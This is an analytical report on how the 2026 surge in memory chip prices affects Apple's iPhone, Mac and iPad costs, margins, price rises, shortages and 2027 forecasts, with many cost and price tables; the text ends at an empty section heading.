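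| Counterpoint | August | Base and Pro models | 256GB or 512GB of NAND flash | Not given | Total cost up $200 to $250 |

MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Max Component Costs Could Rise Nearly $300* (2026) puts the price of NAND flash in the Pro Max at roughly half the estimated cost of all components in the previous model.

### Why the estimates differ

Memory prices were rising so fast that an estimate could be out of date within months. Wccftech reports that the research firm Sigmaintell put a 12GB chip of phone DRAM at $77.10 in the first quarter of 2026 and $145.90 in the second. SemiAnalysis put the price at about $120 around the end of the first quarter.

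This probably explains why the Journal's figure is so low. At TechInsights' earlier prices, the 8GB of DRAM in a base iPhone 17 cost about $26. Replacing it with 12GB at Sigmaintell's first-quarter price would add $51, which leaves about $9 of the Journal's figure for the increase in NAND flash prices. At the second-quarter price, the DRAM alone would add $120.

The memory cost also depends on how much memory Apple puts in the base iPhone 18. In the spring, Saleem expected the cost to discourage Apple from moving from 8GB to 12GB (*A $180 RAM Bill Might Force Apple To Stick With An 8GB iPhone*). But Fortune (2026) points out that Apple's most powerful on-device AI model needs at least 12GB. At TechInsights' June price, the extra 4GB would cost about $48.

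Larger storage accounts for much of the difference between TechInsights' $144 and Counterpoint's $300. At TechInsights' prices, the memory in a phone with 12GB of RAM and 1TB of storage would cost $258 more than before. That leaves about $40 of Counterpoint's figure for the new 2-nanometer processor and other changes, which Bai includes. Bai says the camera also costs slightly more, while the display and some other parts may cost less.

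Counterpoint's estimate of $200 to $250 for the smaller models is harder to reproduce. It reports that average prices rose 400% for DRAM and more than 300% for NAND flash over twelve months. Those increases would add about $195 to TechInsights' starting prices of $39 for DRAM and $13 for NAND flash. The new processor could bring the total into Counterpoint's range, so the two firms mostly disagree about the price of DRAM.

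TrendForce and TechInsights estimated the same model, yet one expected its cost to rise 38% and the other 25%. TrendForce published percentages, but applying them to TechInsights' starting cost of $582 shows where the difference lies:

1. A 38% increase brings the total to $803.
2. Memory's 34% share of that is $273, compared with $196 in TechInsights' estimate.
3. Everything else costs $530, the same as in TechInsights' estimate.

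On this calculation, the gap between 25% and 38% comes entirely from the assumed price of memory. TechInsights made its $196 estimate two months earlier, but applying TrendForce's third-quarter increases would raise it only to about $213 to $223. The remaining difference of $50 to $60 must reflect different assumptions about what Apple pays, or a different starting cost.

TrendForce's figures are at least consistent with one another. If memory accounted for $10 of every $100 of parts a year ago, and the same parts now cost $138, of which memory is 34%, then the cost of memory has risen from $10 to $47, or by about 370%. In September, TrendForce's *Memory Costs Drive Up iPhone 18 Series BOM* (2026) put the increase at nearly 400%. The total cost of the other parts hardly changed, going from $90 to $91, because Apple had negotiated lower prices for some of them.

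### What the 10% and 45% cover

JPMorgan's two percentages are memory's share of an iPhone's materials cost at different dates, and almost certainly include both DRAM and NAND flash. Some coverage treated them as DRAM alone. 9to5Mac's *John Ternus faces critical decisions on iPhone pricing and US manufacturing* used "memory" and "RAM" interchangeably, and Saleem linked the 45% to a $180 RAM cost.

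TechInsights' prices make it unlikely that JPMorgan's figures cover only DRAM. DRAM was 6.7% of the cost of an iPhone 17 Pro, and DRAM and NAND flash together were 8.9%, closer to JPMorgan's 10%. For DRAM alone to reach 45% of the cost of an iPhone 18 Pro, 12GB would have to cost about $475, more than three times the June price.

Wccftech's *Memory Costs Now Make Up Nearly Half Of A Given Smartphone’s BOM* reports that TrendForce also estimated an increase in memory's share of a typical smartphone's parts cost, from 10–15% to 30–40%, based on a phone with 8GB of DRAM and 256GB of NAND flash. TrendForce expects memory's share for the iPhone Pro to pass 40% in the first half of 2027, not far below JPMorgan's upper figure.

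The headlines also reported a rise in memory's share of the cost as a rise in its price. MacRumors wrote that memory costs would quadruple, and 9to5Mac that they would rise by more than 400%. But when memory gets more expensive, the total cost rises too. Suppose a phone's parts cost $100, including $10 for memory, and the cost of the other parts stays at $90.

| Memory cost | Total parts cost | Memory's share |
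|---|---|---|
| $10 | $100 | 10% |
| $40 (four times as much) | $130 | 31% |
| $50 (up 400%) | $140 | 36% |
| $74 (7.4 times as much) | $164 | 45% |

Memory would therefore have to cost more than seven times as much as before to reach a 45% share, unless the other parts became cheaper. In August, TrendForce estimated that memory prices had risen five- to sevenfold since the beginning of 2025.

### From memory prices to gross margin

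The phone example below uses TechInsights' estimates for the 256GB iPhone 17 Pro and 18 Pro. It makes these assumptions:

- Both phones have 12GB of DRAM, and Apple pays the full estimated price for all the memory.
- Other parts and manufacturing cost $530 for each phone.
- Apple receives $1,099, the starting price of the iPhone 17 Pro. In practice, shops and phone carriers keep part of the price of the phones they sell.
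- Shipping, warranty repairs and licenses cost $70. This invented figure makes the margin on the older phone equal to Apple's product margin of 40.7% in the December 2025 quarter.

| | iPhone 17 Pro | iPhone 18 Pro, same price | iPhone 18 Pro, $144 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM, 12GB | $39 | $145 | $145 |
| NAND flash, 256GB | $13 | $51 | $51 |
| Other parts and manufacturing | $530 | $530 | $530 |
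| Shipping, warranty and licenses | $70 | $70 | $70 |
| Cost of sales | $652 | $796 | $796 |
| Selling price | $1,099 | $1,099 | $1,243 |
| Gross profit | $447 | $303 | $447 |
| Gross margin | 40.7% | 27.6% | 36.0% |

If Apple kept the price at $1,099, it would lose about a third of its gross profit on each phone. Charging $144 more would restore the profit in dollars, but the margin would still be almost five percentage points lower.

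TechInsights calculated that Apple would need to charge about $270 more to protect its profit, according to Sohail. The phone's cost rises by 25%, so keeping the same percentage margin requires raising the $1,099 price by 25%, or about $270. Counterpoint's corresponding range is $250 to $350.

A Mac usually has more memory than a phone. Suppose a laptop with 16GB of DRAM and 512GB of NAND flash also sells for $1,099 and starts with the same margin. Recent Macs use the same general type of DRAM as iPhones, so this example uses TechInsights' prices for phone memory. DRAM rises from $3.25 to $12.08 per gigabyte, and NAND flash from about 5 cents to 20 cents. All other costs stay at an assumed $574.

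| | Mac, old memory prices | Mac, new memory prices |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM, 16GB | $52 | $193 |
| NAND flash, 512GB | $26 | $102 |
| All other costs | $574 | $574 |
| Cost of sales | $652 | $869 |
| Gross profit at $1,099 | $447 | $230 |
| Gross margin | 40.7% | 20.9% |

The Mac loses nearly half of its gross profit. Cheap computers are also vulnerable, because even a small amount of memory accounts for a large part of their price. TechInsights' *Apple Q1 2026* (2026) describes the MacBook Neo as a $599 machine that brought Apple new customers. At the same memory prices, a $599 laptop with 8GB of memory and 256GB of storage would cost $109 more to make, or 18% of its price. The increase for the iPhone 18 Pro is 13% of its price.

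### A year of iPhones

MacRumors reports that Apple buys memory for roughly 250 million iPhones a year. An extra $144 per phone would add $36 billion to Apple's annual costs. That figure is close to the $33 billion rise in Apple's purchase obligations only by coincidence.

The annual total depends heavily on which estimate per phone is used. The Journal's estimate of $60 would give a total of $15 billion. Counterpoint's estimate of $200 to $250, which also covers the new processor, would give $50 billion to $63 billion. Even $144 is too high for an average iPhone, since many have less DRAM. At TechInsights' prices, a phone with 8GB of DRAM and 256GB of storage would cost $109 more.

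Apple's accounts show a much smaller effect so far. Its gross profit for the June and September quarters was about $4 billion lower than it would have been at the March quarter's margin, whereas an extra $144 per iPhone would add $18 billion in costs over half a year. But most of the iPhones sold in those two quarters were older models, and Apple had built many of them with cheaper memory.

The December quarter is a fairer test, because Apple is selling the iPhone 18 Pro throughout it. If a third of the year's iPhones sell in that quarter, half with 8GB of memory and half with 12GB, the extra memory would cost about $10.5 billion, before counting Macs and iPads. Yet Apple's forecast implies that a lower product margin than a year earlier will reduce gross profit by only about $3 billion to $5 billion.

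Apple must therefore expect to avoid or recover more than half of the estimated increase. The estimates are probably too high for Apple because of its discounts and older stock, and higher selling prices could cover much of the rest. For example, an average price increase of 4% across its devices would bring in almost $5 billion in the quarter.

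## Price rises, shortages and sales

Apple has passed part of its extra memory cost on to buyers. It raised the starting prices of Macs and iPads by 14% to 33% in June 2026, and iPhone starting prices by $100 in September. Revenue from iPhones and Macs kept growing, while iPad revenue fell by a tenth. These figures do not reliably indicate how buyers reacted, because Apple could not make enough devices and the new iPhone prices applied only to the last days of the September quarter.

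### Macs and iPads

Apple's first changes were small. In March, it raised the MacBook Air's starting price from $999 to $1,099 but doubled the base storage, and it did not charge more for extra RAM, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple raises base price of MacBook Air and MacBook Pro*. In May, it stopped selling the $599 Mac mini, leaving a $799 model with more storage as the cheapest, according to MacRumors' *Apple Hikes M4 Pro Mac Mini Starting Price Amid Rising Memory Costs* (2026).

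In mid-June, Cook said in an interview that shielding customers from the increases had become "unsustainable" (Miller, 2026, *Apple announces significant price increases for MacBooks, iPads, more*). The main round of price rises followed on June 25. The starting prices below come from MacRumors' *Apple Has Raised Prices on 14 Products, Including MacBooks and More* (2026).

| Product | Before | After | Rise |
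|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Neo | $599 | $699 | 17% |
| MacBook Air (512GB) | $1,099 | $1,299 | 18% |
| MacBook Pro (1TB) | $1,699 | $1,999 | 18% |
| iMac | $1,299 | $1,499 | 15% |
| Mac mini, M4 (256GB) | $599 | $799 | 33% |
| Mac mini, M4 Pro | $1,399 | $1,599 | 14% |
| Mac Studio, M4 Max | $1,999 | $2,499 | 25% |
| Mac Studio, M3 Ultra | $3,999 | $5,299 | 33% |
| iPad | $349 | $449 | 29% |
| iPad mini | $499 | $599 | 20% |
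| iPad Air (128GB) | $599 | $749 | 25% |
| iPad Pro (256GB) | $999 | $1,199 | 20% |
| Apple TV 4K (Wi-Fi) | $129 | $199 | 54% |
| HomePod mini | $99 | $129 | 30% |
| HomePod | $299 | $349 | 17% |
| Vision Pro | $3,499 | $3,699 | 6% |

In May, Apple dropped the 256GB Mac mini shown in the table. It brought the model back in June at $799, the price it had charged for the 512GB version a few weeks earlier.

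Prices often rose more for versions with more memory. EveryMac's *June 2026 Apple Price Hikes* (2026) shows that the iPad Air with the most storage went up by $250, other iPad Airs by $150, and the faster M4 Max Mac Studio by $1,000. Apple also withdrew some high-end configurations. In Britain, the basic iPad went up by £80 to £429, but the price of the Vision Pro did not change, according to Which?'s *Apple hikes prices on popular tech* (2026).

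Apple's laptop price rises roughly match the extra cost of the memory. At TechInsights' June prices, a laptop with 16GB of DRAM and 512GB of NAND flash costs about $217 more to make, and Apple raised the MacBook Air's price by $200.

### iPhones

Apple did not raise iPhone prices in June, and analysts expected a large rise in the autumn. In *Apple blames inflationary effect of AI for price hikes*, Ortutay (2026) reported that Nabila Popal of the research firm IDC thought the Pro models might go up by as much as $200. Apple announced the new phones on September 9 and raised starting prices by $100. IDC's *iPhone Event* (2026) called pricing the biggest surprise of the event. The firm had expected a rise of at least $150 for the Pro models, and said the industry had expected the folding iPhone Duo to start at $2,499 instead of the actual $1,999.

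The table uses prices from Dhaka Tribune's *Apple raises prices on every iPhone with 18 series launch* (2026), and Duo prices and DRAM sizes from BGR's *iPhone 18 Pro Vs. iPhone Duo* (2026). For the iPhone 18 Pro models, the earlier price is that of the matching iPhone 17 Pro.

| Model | DRAM | 256GB | 512GB | 1TB | 2TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 17e | 8GB | $699 (was $599) | $899 (was $799) | | |
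| iPhone 17 | 8GB | $899 (was $799) | $1,099 (was $999) | | |
| iPhone Air | 12GB | $1,099 (was $999) | $1,299 (was $1,199) | $1,699 (was $1,399) | |
| iPhone 18 Pro | 12GB | $1,199 (was $1,099) | $1,399 (was $1,299) | $1,799 (was $1,499) | $2,399 (new) |
| iPhone 18 Pro Max | 12GB | $1,299 (was $1,199) | $1,499 (was $1,399) | $1,899 (was $1,599) | $2,499 (was $1,999) |
| iPhone Duo | 12GB | $1,999 (new) | $2,199 (new) | $2,599 (new) | $3,199 (new) |

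The iPhone 16, which has 128GB of storage, also went up by $100, to $799.

The price increase is much larger than the advertised $100 for models with a lot of storage. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro's $100 Price Increase is Actually $300* (2026) reports that the 1TB iPhone 18 Pro costs $300 more than its predecessor, and the 2TB Pro Max costs $500 more. In Canada, the Pro's price rose by C$150 for the smaller storage sizes and C$450 for 1TB, according to iPhone in Canada's *iPhone 18 Pro Canadian Pricing* (2026).

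At TechInsights' prices, the memory in the 256GB Pro costs $144 more than before, and Apple charges $100 more for the phone. The memory in the 1TB Pro costs about $258 more, and Apple charges $300 more. So Apple seems to absorb part of the increase on its basic models and recover all of it on the models with the most storage.

The $100 increase understates the change for older phones. Apple normally cuts the price of the previous year's standard iPhone by $100 when new models arrive, according to BGR. The iPhone 17 would then have fallen to $699 in September. It costs $899, which is $200 more than buyers waiting for the usual discount would have expected.

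Apple did not raise all of its prices. The new Apple Watches start at the same prices as last year's, and the AirPods 5 lowered the starting price for noise cancellation from $179 to $129. Both products contain far less memory than a phone or a computer. The Macs with M6 processors, announced on October 27, also cost the same as the models they replaced, according to *New M6 Macs buck Apple's second wave of price hikes* (Mendes, 2026). Their prices almost certainly include the June increase, since returning to the earlier prices would have been a cut.

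### What Apple could not make

Some buyers could not get a device even at the new prices. The main cause of the shortages changed during the year.

| Period | Products in short supply | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| June quarter | Mac, and to a lesser extent iPhone and iPad | Processors, and more demand than Apple had planned for |
| September quarter | iPhone, Mac and iPad | Processors |
| December quarter (Apple's forecast) | Mac and iPad | Memory |

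In April, Cook blamed the coming Mac shortages largely on "off the charts" demand for the MacBook Neo and also mentioned a tight supply of advanced chips, according to Financial Radars' *Apple Warns It Will Be Hit by Memory Squeeze*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. By the end of July, Apple expected the constraints to increase significantly and affect all three product lines, iClarified reported. In November, Khan said the pressure on processors was easing but Macs and iPads would probably be scarce throughout the holiday quarter, according to Snell.

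The iPhone may be missing from that forecast because Apple is giving it priority for memory, though Apple has not said so. A company short of processors can do little until the factory delivers more, but one short of memory can choose which products get it, provided they use similar chips. Apple would have good reason to favor the iPhone, which brings in more revenue per gigabyte of DRAM. An iPhone 18 Pro needs 12GB and sells for $1,199, while a MacBook Air needs 16GB and sells for $1,299.

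The iPhone Duo shortage had another cause. IDC expected the phone to be hard to make in large numbers at first, and forecast shipments of about ten million in its first 12 months.

### Why revenue does not show how buyers reacted

In the September quarter, iPhone revenue rose 17.5% from a year earlier and Mac revenue 23.7%, while iPad revenue fell 10.4%, according to Six Colors' *Apple announces record $114.5B fourth-quarter results* (2026). iPhone and Mac revenue had grown faster in the June quarter, by 22% and 29%.

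*Apple posts record September quarter under new CEO* (Li, 2026) attributed the record revenue to strong sales of the iPhone 18 Pro and the Mac "despite price increases". For the iPhone, this is weak evidence about the effect of higher prices, because they applied to so little of the quarter. The iPhone 18 Pro went on sale on September 18 and the quarter ended on September 26, so the new Pro prices applied to nine days of sales. The older phones had cost more for less than three weeks when the quarter ended. The Duo reached shops on October 23, according to Cult of Mac, so it added nothing to the quarter's sales.

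Mac and iPad buyers paid the higher prices all quarter. Apple does not publish quarterly unit sales, so the number of devices sold can't be worked out from revenue without knowing the average price.

| | Change in revenue | Change in units if the average price did not change | If it rose 10% | If it rose 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac | +23.7% | +24% | +12% | +3% |
| iPad | −10.4% | −10% | −19% | −25% |

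Any of these is possible for the Mac. List prices rose by 14% or more, but the popular $699 MacBook Neo, which did not exist a year earlier, lowers the average price. Ternus said Apple sold more Macs in fiscal 2026 than in any previous year, which rules out a collapse in demand, but the higher prices were in effect for only the last three months of that year.

The iPad had no new cheap model to lower its average price, and its starting prices rose by 20% to 29%. Apple therefore probably sold about a fifth to a quarter fewer iPads than a year earlier. That would be the clearest sign in Apple's results that higher prices put buyers off, although at least four other things could have contributed:

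- iPads were in short supply.
- Sales were already weak in the June quarter, before the price rise could have had much effect, according to Shrivastava (2026), in *Apple postQ*.
- Some people may have been waiting for the new iPad mini, which Apple unveiled in late October, as Miller (2026), in *New MacBook Pro, iPad mini, and more now available for pre-order*, reported.
- Cook had announced that prices would rise about a week before they did, so others may have bought early, in the June quarter.

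Kevan Parekh offered another explanation, that the basic iPad had sold unusually well a year before. He had already used it in April to prepare investors for weak iPad sales in the June quarter, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Snell was not convinced when Parekh repeated it in November.

Shortages make revenue even harder to interpret. Suppose Apple can build 6 million Macs in a quarter, and 8 million people would buy one at $1,000 but only 7 million at $1,200. Apple sells 6 million either way. If it charges the higher price, its revenue rises by 20%, from $6 billion to $7.2 billion, even though a million fewer people are willing to buy a Mac.

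The shipment figures for early 2026 predate the iPhone price rise. TechInsights counted 61.5 million iPhones in the March quarter at an average wholesale price of $927, or about $57 billion in total. According to Financial Radars, Counterpoint ranked Apple first in smartphone market share that quarter, the first time Apple had led in a first quarter.

Apple has moved the standard iPhone 18 to the spring, so the company's shipments could fall this autumn even if the prices deter no buyers. According to IDC, the last two standard models made up 16% of Apple's shipments in their first two quarters on sale.

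### Samsung and the PC makers

Apple was late to raise prices. By the end of June, Dell, HP, Lenovo and Asus had raised prices or put less memory in their products, according to Oreskovic. MacRumors reports that Samsung had also raised prices. On the same day as Apple, Microsoft announced increases of $100 to $150 for its Xbox consoles and said it would stop selling the version with the most storage.

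Reducing a computer's memory without lowering its price is a less visible kind of price rise. If a laptop still sells for $800 but comes with 8GB of DRAM instead of 16GB, the buyer gets a worse computer for the same money. Price lists therefore understate how much the shortage has cost customers of companies that did this.

Rising memory prices hurt HP sooner than Apple. In February, HP's finance chief told investors that memory prices were roughly doubling from one quarter to the next. HP had protected its margin until then by cutting costs, changing its products and raising prices, but it expected operating profit in its PC business to stay below its long-term range for the rest of the year. Apple's margin was still rising in the March quarter.

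Samsung's phone and network business lost money in the third quarter while its memory business earned record profits. Chinese brands such as Xiaomi may have been hit earlier than Apple because they settled their first-quarter memory contracts later.

### The argument that Apple benefits

Investors appear to have thought that expensive memory would hurt other computer makers more than Apple. Apple's shares fell nearly 5% on the day it raised its prices, but Dell's fell more than 8%, according to Euronext. Several analysts quoted by Euronext said that rivals might have to raise prices more sharply than Apple, because its close ties with suppliers had protected it from the full increase in memory costs.

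Chen (2026), in the DIGITIMES analysis *Apple isn't a victim of memory price surge; it's the biggest winner*, objects to treating Apple's price rises like everyone else's. On this view, a shortage that hurts the whole industry can still help its strongest company if weaker rivals have to raise prices more and lose customers to it.

A hypothetical rival to the iPhone 17 sells for $500, makes a gross profit of $100 and has the same 8GB of DRAM and 256GB of NAND flash. TechInsights' prices imply that memory for each phone would cost an extra $109, which would turn the gross profit into a $9 loss if the phone's price and other costs stayed the same.

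| | iPhone 17 | Rival phone |
|---|---|---|
| Price before | $799 | $500 |
| Extra memory cost | $109 | $109 |
| Extra cost as a share of the price | 14% | 22% |
| Price after | $899 | $609 |
| Price rise | 13% | 22% |

If the rival kept its price at $500, it would lose money on every phone. If it passed on the whole cost, the iPhone would cost 48% more than the rival's phone instead of 60% more. Apple would gain this advantage even if it paid the same for memory as everyone else, and a discount on memory would add to it. The rival could avoid some of the extra cost by using less memory, but its phone would then compare less well with Apple's.

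The evidence on market share gives the argument some support. Apple led in smartphones early in the year. In October, MacRumors credited the MacBook Neo with helping Apple outpace rivals in a shrinking market, and in November Apple said the Mac was taking share from competitors. But the smartphone lead came before Apple raised iPhone prices, and a new $599 laptop would probably have won customers in a normal year too.

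China is a counterexample to the idea that expensive memory is driving customers from weaker brands to Apple. It has many cheaper local phones, so the shift should appear there early. But Chen's newspaper reported on the day of the analysis that the iPhone had lost market share in China while domestic brands kept theirs. Apple's sales there were more than $1 billion below analysts' estimates in the September quarter, according to Parekh.

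Apple's gross profit in the September quarter was about $2.7 billion lower than it would have been at the March quarter's margin. With a product margin of about 36%, Apple would have needed roughly $7.5 billion of additional device sales to make up for that. Its device revenue grew by about $9 billion from a year earlier, so the shortage would have offset the lost profit only if about four-fifths of that growth came from customers who left other brands because of memory prices. Apple's own price rises, the MacBook Neo and strong iPhone demand explain much of the growth.

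Shortages also limit how many customers Apple can win. Its rivals look weakest in personal computers, but Macs are expected to be scarce until the end of the year. Apple has probably lost less than other device makers, and a customer who switches to Apple now may buy its services for years. So far, though, only the companies that sell memory have clearly profited from its high price.

### The start of the holiday season

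The early signs concern availability more than sales. In mid-November, MacRumors reported that Apple was continuing to bring forward delivery dates for the iPhone Duo. Increased production is a more likely explanation than slowing orders, because demand had been well above supply at launch and IDC had expected manufacturing to be the first limit.

Early Black Friday offers included a record low price of $69.99 for four AirTags and large discounts on Apple's iPhone cases. A tracking tag needs very little memory and a case needs none, so these offers aren't evidence about the shortage. Discounts on Macs or iPads would be more informative, since shops have little reason to discount products they expect to run out of. Apple chose the MacBook Neo for its holiday advertisement, which suggests that it expected to have some to sell.

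## Forecasts for 2027

Apple's gross margin will probably be lower in fiscal 2027 than in fiscal 2026, even if memory prices stop rising. Most forecasts made since Apple's November results expect DRAM prices to rise slowly in the first half of 2027 and NAND flash prices to fall from the start of the year. DRAM prices are more likely to fall in 2028.

### Apple's guidance and analysts' models

Apple forecasts its margin only one quarter ahead, at 45% to 46% for the December quarter. For later quarters, Ternus said only that memory would cost more. In its annual report, Apple said it expects shortages and rising costs for memory and storage to intensify, according to EconoTimes' *Apple, Samsung Electronics Near Multiyear DRAM Supply Deal* (2026). Apple probably knows more than it has published, since it reportedly agreed in September to Samsung's much higher prices for early 2027. Li saw that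 decision and an iPhone price rise of only $100 as a sign that Apple would absorb some of the cost to protect its sales.

Most published analyst views of the full year are older and concern sales more than margins. In June, Gene Munster, a longtime Apple analyst, expected higher prices to lift growth in fiscal 2027, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple’s FY27 growth gets a pricing lift* (2026). He could be right about growth even if the margin falls.

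### Price forecasts

DRAM and NAND flash prices rose together in 2026, but TrendForce expects them to diverge in 2027. Chinese cloud companies have cut their orders for both, partly because they cannot get enough AI processors. A company that lacks processors for its next data center can wait to buy storage. American cloud companies quickly bought the DRAM this freed up, but their extra orders for storage drives did not make up for the Chinese cuts, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026).

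NAND flash supply is also growing faster. TrendForce estimates that output will grow 25% to 30% in 2027 (권, 2026, *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*). Part of that growth will come from chips with more layers and more bits in each cell. Phone and PC makers may put less storage in each device to keep prices down.

| Forecaster | Date (2026) | Forecast | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | November 2 | Gross margin of 45–46% in the December quarter; memory more expensive after that | Memory prices keep rising |
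| TrendForce, central case for DRAM | November 18 and 27 | Up 5–10%, 3–8% and 0–5% in the first three quarters of 2027; first fall in early 2028 | American cloud companies buy what Chinese ones give up |
| TrendForce, weaker case for DRAM | November 27 | First fall in October–December 2027 | Server makers cut purchases and buyers use up their stock |
| TrendForce, NAND flash | November 25 | Down 0–5% in January–March 2027; all types falling from April | Supply grows while Chinese orders shrink |
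| Counterpoint | November 18 | Smaller DRAM rises until March 2027, then stable around midyear | AI demand keeps pressure on costs |
| Goldman Sachs | November 24 | 2027 possibly the tightest year for DRAM supply in 15 years; caution about 2028 | Not given |
| Samsung | October 29 | Shortage through 2028 | New factories take time |
| SK Hynix | October 28 | Nearly all DRAM and HBM capacity taken through 2029 | Customers sign the contracts under negotiation |
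| Team Group | September 15 | Worse shortage in 2027 | Long contracts leave less for other buyers |

The quarterly DRAM figures and Counterpoint's view come from EconoTimes. TrendForce added a weaker case because US policy could slow data center construction and Nvidia might change how it helps finance "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI computing power, according to 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). 第一财经 also reported Goldman's view.

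Small quarterly price increases can still raise Apple's annual memory costs substantially. At the midpoints of TrendForce's ranges, standard DRAM would cost 83% more on average in fiscal 2027 than in fiscal 2026, because fiscal 2026 began before most of the surge. If the price had stayed at its September 2026 level, the average would still be 49% higher.

Cheaper NAND flash will offset only part of the rise in DRAM prices. In June, TechInsights estimated the cost of the DRAM in a 256GB iPhone 18 Pro at $145 and the NAND flash at $51. If DRAM prices rose 7.5% and NAND flash prices fell 2.5%, the midpoints of the forecast ranges for early 2027, the phone's memory would cost about $10 more. The increase would be about $6 for the 1TB version, which has four times the storage.

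Spot prices at the end of November fit this split. 권 (2026), in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*, reported small falls for both DRAM and NAND. A standard DDR5 chip still cost $60.33, or about $30 a gigabyte, more than twice TechInsights' June estimate for phone DRAM. NAND flash cost about 22 cents a gigabyte, close to TechInsights' 20 cents. The chips compared are not identical, but DRAM sellers have much more room than NAND sellers to demand higher contract prices.

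### Who gains from a forecast of scarcity

Gerry Chen, general manager of Team Group, is the main source on the coming shortage in Han (2026), *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*. Team Group sells memory modules, and its existing stock becomes more valuable when prices rise. Like the big memory makers, it gains when customers expect a long shortage.

TrendForce sells research to both buyers and sellers, so its interest is less clear. *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026) contrasts TrendForce's forecast with the memory makers'. TrendForce's forecast does conflict with Samsung's, since prices rarely fall during a shortage. SK Hynix's statement is easier to reconcile with TrendForce's, because a company can sell all its output through 2029 and still earn less for it if its contracts allow prices to change.

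Samsung and TrendForce also disagree about the neoclouds. Kwon reported that Samsung executive Kim Yong-kwan, speaking at a conference on November 18, said they make up only about 8% of the market and considered their financial difficulties a limited threat to AI's growth. But a small group of buyers can affect prices when supply is fixed, just as a small loss of supply did when prices were rising.

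### When new factories will produce

New factories will add little to Apple's supply in fiscal 2027, which ends in September. The dates below, except M15X's, are from the companies' plans in late 2025 and early 2026, so some may have changed.

| Company | Factory | Planned production |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | M15X, South Korea | Full capacity by the end of 2026, largely for HBM |
| SK Hynix | First Yongin factory, South Korea | First clean room opens in early 2027 |
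| Micron | First new factory in Idaho | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Samsung | P5, South Korea | 2028 |
| Micron | Second new factory in Idaho | Around the end of 2028 |

Memory from Micron's first new Idaho factory is unlikely to reach many iPhones before 2028. After the factory produces its first wafers, Micron will still have to install more equipment, reduce the number of faulty chips and have customers test the memory before the factory can supply useful amounts for phones.

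In the short term, supply to some buyers may shrink. The 30% to 50% cut that Han reported is more plausible as a drop in the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts than as a drop in total production.

### Chinese memory makers

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest DRAM maker, and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) is its largest NAND flash maker. YMTC shipped 14% of the world's NAND flash in the second quarter of 2026, behind only Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Counterpoint figures that 권 cites. TrendForce found that YMTC had recently become more flexible on price.

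According to Constantin's *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT* (2026), the Financial Times reported in June that Apple was asking the US government for approval to buy DRAM from CXMT. By August, Apple was testing CXMT's chips in iPhones and MacBooks for sale in China, according to iClarified's *Apple Tests CXMT Memory for iPhones and MacBooks Amid Supply Crunch* (2026).

Apple wanted political cover more than legal permission to buy memory chips from CXMT. The company is on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies with alleged ties to China's military, but the list does not bar Apple from buying its chips, according to the Financial Times report summarized in Qi (2026), *Apple reportedly seeks clearance to source CXMT chips*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in August that the administration opposed such purchases. Stanciuc (2026), in *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese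 memory chips*, pointed out that no rule prevented Apple from buying the chips off the shelf.

Starting in December 2027, a separate law will prohibit federal agencies from buying electronics that contain CXMT or YMTC chips. This gives Apple a good reason to keep those chips out of devices sold in the United States, even though the law does not cover private customers.

In 2022, Apple shelved a plan to use YMTC's NAND flash in iPhones after objections in Congress and new US export controls. This time, *Apple, Micron's clash over CXMT puts White House in the middle* (Hess, 2026) reports that Micron, which would lose business to CXMT, has lobbied against the purchases. A report in late August claimed that President Trump would allow them after a September visit by President Xi, but *US may give go-ahead for Apple to use CXMT, YMTC memory* (Evans, 2026) warns that the report relied heavily on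 a single social media post.

Even with approval, the benefit would be limited. Greater China brought in $82.4 billion of Apple's $479 billion revenue in fiscal 2026, according to figures from Michael Parekh. If Chinese chips went into every device sold there, they would free roughly a sixth of the memory Apple buys from other suppliers for devices sold elsewhere. CXMT is unlikely to supply that much soon, because its factories were already full in August (Yang, 2026, *Trump weighs Apple China chip deal as CXMT runs full*). Most of China's planned new capacity should become available within two years, EconoTimes reported. Cook said in July that more suppliers could ease the shortage, though it was unclear whether they would lower prices, according to Supply Chain Dive.

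### The risk in long commitments

Apple's larger commitments make it less likely to run out of memory, but they could leave it with too much memory, or with memory that costs too much, if the market weakens. The size of that risk depends on the price terms. Suppose Apple agrees to buy a billion gigabytes of DRAM a year, enough for about 83 million phones with 12GB each, when the market price is $12 a gigabyte.

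| Contract | Market price rises to $16 | Market price falls to $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of $12 | Apple saves $4 billion a year | Apple overpays by $8 billion |
| Market price, between $8 and $14 | Apple saves $2 billion | Apple overpays by $4 billion |
| Market price, no limits | No saving | No overpayment |

A fall from $12 to $4 is severe, but the contract price of a common PC memory chip also fell by about two-thirds between September 2018 and the end of 2019.

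Apple's reported deal with Samsung, still unsigned in mid-November, is closest to the last row. If iPhone sales fell and Apple needed only 800 million gigabytes, the deal's minimum volume would still require it to buy the other 200 million, for $800 million at the lower price. Apple would then have to store or resell them in a weak market. A minimum price of the kind 신 described would add to the loss.

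Refusing to sign a long-term contract is also risky. Samsung has reportedly put 70% of its general-purpose DRAM under five-year contracts (Shaik, 2026, *Samsung secures its profits for the next 5 years amid AI boom*). A buyer without one would have to compete for the remaining 30%.

Apple made a similar bet in November 2005, when it signed agreements with five companies to secure NAND flash through 2010 and promised to prepay $1.25 billion. NAND flash prices then fell steeply. Whether Apple overpaid is unknown because it did not publish its price terms, but it did use the supply as sales of flash-based iPods grew and the iPhone arrived in 2007. A volume commitment is much safer for a company whose needs are growing quickly, and Apple's need for memory is unlikely to grow as fast now.

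At the end of September, only $7.0 billion of Apple's manufacturing obligations were due more than a year later, so its exposure to a distant price fall was still small. The nearer risk is that Apple ordered NAND flash at fixed prices in the summer of 2026, in which case it could be paying above the market price by the following spring.

### Three scenarios for fiscal 2027

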